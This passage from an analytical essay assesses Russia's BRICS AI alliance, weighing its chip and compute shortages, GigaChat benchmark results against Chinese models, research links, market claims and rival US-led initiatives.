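Supporters of these bodies can point to how many countries other initiatives leave out. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of them. Rules made without those countries may neglect their languages or assume regulators they can't afford. Vedyakhin warned in India of an "AI gap" between countries with access to the technology and countries without it. That gap is real, though Sberbank would profit from closing it with its own products.

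So far, the Rio and Astana statements are only soft law, meaning commitments that nobody can enforce. Soft law can still influence binding law. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has non-binding principles on AI, and the European Union drew on their definition of AI when it wrote its binding AI Act. For the BRICS texts to have a similar effect, a member would have to copy them into its own legislation. A law in India or Brazil that followed the Rio statement would be much better evidence of influence than another declaration.

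The other objection is that WAICO will mainly extend China's influence. The voting rule offers some protection, because China can't outvote the rest. But influence in such organisations also comes from paying for the staff, drafting the documents and supplying the technology, and China is better placed than any other known signatory to do all three. A poor country might reasonably accept this in return for training and a say in decisions, particularly if nobody else is offering either.

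Russia's position is more awkward. Putin has complained about foreign AI, but he is now helping to build WAICO, in which China is the strongest AI power. He may calculate that Chinese influence is friendlier than American influence, or that Russia will have more say inside WAICO than outside it. Either reason is defensible, but the arrangement gives Russia a junior role in the "multipolar" order that Putin once hoped to organise through BRICS.

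## Can the alliance weaken American dominance of AI?

The network has little chance of weakening American dominance of AI by itself. American companies lead because they have huge numbers of chips, the best models, researchers from all over the world and customers nearly everywhere. A rival alliance would need other sources for much of this. China could supply a good part, but it doesn't need a Russian-run network to do so.

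### Compute

Russia's biggest problem is that it can't make modern chips. Leading AI companies use 3-nanometre chips, while Russia aims by 2030 to master 28-nanometre production, a technology from 2011, according to Sokolov's January 2026 analysis, *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, refused to manufacture two Russian-designed processors because of sanctions, according to The Insider.

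Russia therefore depends on imports. Its imports of graphics processors and other AI chips were 84% lower in 2024 than before the 2022 invasion, according to a Wall Street Journal finding cited in the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*. The figure leaves out some shipments through third countries, so the real fall was probably smaller. Sokolov describes the Delta Sprut XL, a Russian machine marketed by its maker as the country's most powerful AI platform. It holds up to 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which nobody may legally export to Russia. Smuggling can evidently supply chips for some servers, but American and Chinese companies train their models on clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

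Russia's best-known AI supercomputers, such as Yandex's Chervonenkis and Sberbank's Christofari Neo, date from before the sanctions tightened, according to an August 2026 commentary on the Chinese site ifeng. They mostly use old Nvidia chips, and Chervonenkis has fallen out of the top hundred in the TOP500 ranking. Meanwhile, Russian companies' use of graphics processors in the cloud rose 507% in a year, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*, and the most common was the A4000, a modest Nvidia card.

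In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Sber and Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The sites held roughly 11% of the country's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Most services are running again, but full repairs could take six months, and Yandex permanently lost about 3% of the affected cloud data. This is a serious problem for Russia, which wants foreign governments to trust it with their AI.

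Gref said in May 2026 that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. But according to Reuters (2026), the best of these, Huawei's Ascend 950, still trails the H200, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are rushing to order it. There is no sign that the network has helped its members buy chips.

Putin's answer is energy, as it was in Astana. At the APEC summit he cited a forecast that by 2030 the world's data centres will use as much energy as Japan does now, Kommersant reported. A week later Dmitriev of RDIF called cheap electricity a competitive advantage for Russia, according to Vedomosti.

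Cheap power would make Chinese or older chips more tolerable, because less efficient chips need more electricity for the same work. But Russia would still need a great many of them, and the power isn't always available. The Moscow Times reports that Russia's AI industry was already struggling to get electricity as well as chips, and Computer Weekly describes a lack of suitable data-centre sites in Moscow and St Petersburg. According to a summary by AllMind, Vedyakhin has put the cost of new power generation at 40 trillion roubles over 16 years, with another 5 trillion for grids, a total of more than half a trillion dollars.

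Russia's partners also have plenty of energy. BRICS countries generated 46% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to BRICS Business Magazine's *Silicon Diplomacy* (2025). In the same article, Nikita Nikolaev, chief operating officer of the Russian company Celsus, says data centres still cost more in BRICS countries than in the West because the graphics processors come from abroad. If he is right, cheap power does not yet offset the cost of importing chips.

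### Models

Russia is at least one of the few countries with its own AI models. Sber launched GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026 and promoted it as able to complete multi-step tasks, according to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026). Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026) reports that Sber also presented GigaChat 4 37B and new image and video models.

The evidence on the previous flagship, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, is better. Sber's model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, compares the model with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The scores are for "base" models, before the extra training that turns them into assistants.

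| Base model | Parameters (billions) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3.1 | 700 | 79.89 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 430 | 85.28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 685 | 87.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 | 88.68 |

Sber made real progress by improving the score with a much smaller model. But DeepSeek's V4 Flash is even smaller and does better. DeepSeek's top model, V4 Pro, scored about 150 on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI. Grok 4.3 Beta, from the American company xAI, scored 149, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153. These models all date from spring 2026, and their margins of error overlap, so the leading Chinese models were competitive with at least some American ones.

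Estimates of Russia's lag in AI vary widely. Russian industry leaders put it at about six months in bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025), while a government-linked centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics put it at three to five years, according to Sokolov. Benchmark scores and release dates suggest a lag in between, perhaps one to two years. In 2026, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra hadn't quite caught up with DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, which was released in September 2025. When Sber added a reasoning version in September 2026, Dexter's *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini* (2026) called it Russia's answer to two models that were by then well over a year old.

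Russia's lag could be longer than the scores suggest, because most of them come from Sber. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, found that an earlier GigaChat model with public weights did much worse than its Chinese and American equivalents. He was suspicious of Sber's closed model because its coding score was so much higher, at 0.871 compared with 0.378. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but the jump was indeed odd. Yandex's results are even harder to judge. According to ifeng, Yandex's own tests found that YandexGPT 5.1 Pro matched top commercial models on over 60% of certain Russian-language tasks, but that is little evidence of how it would perform in Portuguese or Amharic.

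### Do the partners need Russia?

Even a good Russian model would face competition from free Chinese ones. Anyone can download and run DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that Epoch AI lists as free of restrictions. An Ethiopian ministry with enough computing power could train such a model further on Amharic texts and run it on its own servers without Russian permission.

Russian companies already build on Chinese models. Wizwand's *Advanced Reasoning on ruMATH-500* collects scores on a Russian-language mathematics test from December 2025. T-pro 2.0, which the Russian bank T-Bank built on Alibaba's open Qwen models, scored 94%, against 70.2% for Sber's GigaChat 2 Max and 68.2% for YandexGPT5-Pro. The comparison is a bit unfair, since those two were not designed for long reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 76.6%. Still, T-Bank got a better result in Russian by adapting a Chinese model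 than Sber and Yandex did with their own.

Russia's first federal AI law, in force since September 2026, allows some reliance on foreign technology. According to the Atlantic Council, it applies to models with at least a billion parameters and creates two privileged categories. A Russian developer must control a "sovereign" model throughout its life and be able to reproduce it fully, while a "national" model can include foreign components under open licences.

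Vedyakhin told Reuters in June 2026 that Sber was aiming to sell to countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want their own AI but can't afford to build it. He admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but said they would be cheaper and easier to adapt. This is a reasonable business, because many governments lack the engineers to adapt an open model and may prefer to pay someone to do it.

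But the law makes that offer less attractive. Sovereign and national models must produce their answers and store their data in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia. They must also pass a check against "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A foreign government might get a separate version on its own servers, but the law doesn't settle who would control the updates, the filters or the customer's data. If the service ran from Russia, the customer would depend on Russian law and on data centres within range of Ukrainian drones. Such a service would also fit poorly with Putin's 2024 recommendation that countries have AI based on their own worldview.

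### Research links

Shared research is closer to what the network was designed for, and a study of semiconductor science gives some idea of where Russia stands. In *Fragmentation of Global Science and the Role of BRICS*, Valitova, Sheresheva and Oskin found more than 688,000 publications on semiconductors from 1965 to 2025 in the Web of Science, a database of academic journals. They linked countries whose researchers had written papers together and compared 2000–2021 with 2022–2025. For each country, they measured how many links it had, how often it connected countries that weren't directly linked, how many steps separated it from the others, and how well connected its partners were.

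They concluded that China had become the centre of the co-author network and that India had strengthened its ties with BRICS and other developing countries. Russia's role had declined markedly after Western institutions stopped working with it. All three authors work in Moscow, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the decline.

They say China has taken over a connecting role that the United States and the European Union once had, but they also rank the United States ahead of China both for the number of links and for connecting other countries. Those rankings probably cover the whole period since 2000, which would hide a recent change. Software that grouped countries by how much they published together put China with the United States and Japan, India with Saudi Arabia, and Russia with Spain and Brazil. BRICS was not a research bloc in this field, though it may be slowly becoming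 one.

The study is about semiconductors, so it is only indirect evidence on AI, and a comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of sanctions from the effects of emigration or the war. Joint papers are also weak evidence of joint product development. As Valitova and colleagues note, American export rules exempt published basic research, so scientists can keep publishing together even though the rules forbid them to develop technology together.

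The network has brought researchers together for its foresight study, but Russia's more basic problem is that it spends too little on research and loses too many people. According to the Atlantic Council, it spent 0.94% of GDP on research and development in 2023, against 2.6% in China. Workshops in Morocco and Serbia won't bring back the people who have left, whom the ifeng commentary compares to youth academy players who spend their prime at foreign clubs.

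### Markets

Defense One's *Russia aims to ride the BRICS to AI victory* cites an analysis by Yakov and Partners, a Moscow consultancy, which indicates that 100 of the largest companies in BRICS countries are moving away from Western models such as OpenAI's towards Chinese, Russian and Emirati ones.

The number is less impressive than it sounds. A hundred companies is a small sample for economies with nearly half the world's people, and very large firms, many with close ties to the state, have unusual reasons to avoid American suppliers. "Moving away" could mean anything from cancelling a contract to testing a second model. The claim also combines three suppliers, so if most of these companies are choosing DeepSeek or Qwen, it is evidence of China's success and almost no evidence of Russia's.

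Yakov and Partners also has an interest in the answer. It was McKinsey's Russian office until 2022, and it sells advice to the kind of large company that it hopes will adopt AI. It estimates that generative AI could be worth $350–600 billion to BRICS economies by 2030. It puts the technology's total potential at $0.9–1.4 trillion, or about 20% of the impact of all AI. That implies $4.5–7 trillion for AI as a whole, whereas Chernyshenko, the deputy prime minister, spoke of $2–3 trillion. More importantly, these are estimates of what companies would gain from using AI, and a Brazilian bank would gain just as much from an American model that worked equally well.

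Russia's home market gives Sber and Yandex only a small base. The browser with Yandex's Alice AI assistant has 71 million monthly users, according to ifeng, but Russia's market for AI software was worth only about $318 million in 2025, according to bne IntelliNews. The Moscow Times (2026) reported in June that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, while Russia's central bank is worried about the debts of Russian technology companies.

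The network was supposed to open foreign markets. But in August 2025, eight months after its launch, Nikolaev, a manager at a Russian AI company, told BRICS Business Magazine that Russian companies badly needed a single platform for finding partners in BRICS countries. He said they were still searching by themselves or relying on trade missions. Judging by his account, the network was probably doing little to help them.

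### Divided loyalties

Several of Russia's partners also belong to the US-led Pax Silica, which aims to build "trusted" supply chains for AI, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its members hope for investment, technology and access to one another's markets. Kazakhstan joined on 25 June 2026, four weeks after hosting Putin's speech in Astana. Pax Silica then had 15 participating countries, including India and the United Arab Emirates but not Brazil, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Kazakhstan also signed a separate statement with the United States on AI research, computing infrastructure and access to trusted models.

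India matters most because it is a large BRICS member with an association in the network, but also wants a place in the supply chain that the United States is building. The United Arab Emirates needs Russian AI less because it has its own open model, Falcon. Brazil has fewer supply-chain commitments to the United States because it has stayed out of Pax Silica, but that does not mean it sides with Russia.

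Nothing in Kazakhstan's account suggests that members of Pax Silica must break with Russia, and most of these governments would rather deal with everybody. But the United States can help a country get chips, while Russia is looking for chips itself. A government that had to choose would have strong practical reasons to side with the United States or China.

### How seriously to take it

In a June 2025 Defense One commentary, Ivana Stradner and Emily Hester of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argued that Russia is "gaining traction in the AI race" because of its BRICS alliance. They cited the Yakov and Partners study, the spread of the Russian code of ethics, and Russian agreements with China and Iran. They wanted Washington to form an AI coalition of democracies and to extend export controls on advanced chips to every country in the BRICS alliance.

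"Putin's BRICS AI alliance" was right that Russia was putting diplomatic effort into AI and that other countries were interested. But signatures and agreements are weak evidence of progress, and the commentary does not identify a competitive model or a large computing cluster that the alliance produced. Its advice on export controls looks worse now because following it would have meant cutting off India, which has since joined the kind of American-led coalition the commentary advocated.

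Chinese scholars see both more promise and more obstacles in BRICS cooperation. Jiang (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, argues in *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* that the members share a need to modernise their industries, gain a say in international rules and escape technological restrictions. All 11 countries that the report counts as members have a national AI strategy or policy. But the report also lists obstacles, including a wide gap in AI capability between members, incompatible laws, different ideas of sovereignty and different degrees of dependence on Western technology. Writing in July 2026, 19 months after the network's launch, Jiang adds that BRICS lacks joint platforms for making its members' voices heard.

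Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, is much harsher. He calls GigaChat a niche product, mainly for the Russian state, and blames Russia's weak position in AI on poor property rights, the lack of independent courts and the concentration of power. His best evidence is that successful technology companies with Russian founders now operate elsewhere, such as Nebius, which sells AI computing power to Microsoft from the Netherlands. His general rule that countries ruled by a small circle are bound to stagnate technologically is much less convincing, because China is an exception. But his narrower point about Russia fits the evidence on chips, models and emigration.

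A good reply to the sceptics is that Russia may gain from the alliance without ever producing a leading model. The Atlantic Council's analysis suggests that Russia's influence may depend more on getting into foreign state institutions early than on having the best technology, and that the network could help it find buyers. A ministry that has built its services around GigaChat would find it expensive to switch. Putin has also somewhat lowered the standard for success. At AI Journey in November 2026, he revised his old remark about the "ruler of the world" and said that even the newest models don't guarantee superiority, according to RBC.

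Russia's ideas about AI may also spread more widely than its products. *The rise of AI sovereignty* (Asmolov, 2026) examines "AI sovereignty" as a concept that authoritarian governments can use to influence how the world governs AI. It connects the concept with reflexive control, a Soviet theory about shaping an opponent's view of a situation so that the opponent freely makes the choice you want. If more governments come to see foreign AI as a threat to their sovereignty, American companies could lose customers even where Sber wins none. It would be hard to credit Russia with much of this, though, since India and many European governments have their own reasons to want independence from American suppliers.

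The diplomatic benefits are plausible and require little of Russia, but they would weaken American dominance only slightly. China would also get some of the benefit. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that Russia is exchanging one foreign dependence for another. If Gref gets the Chinese chips he wants, a government that buys GigaChat to avoid relying on America will be relying on both Russia and China.
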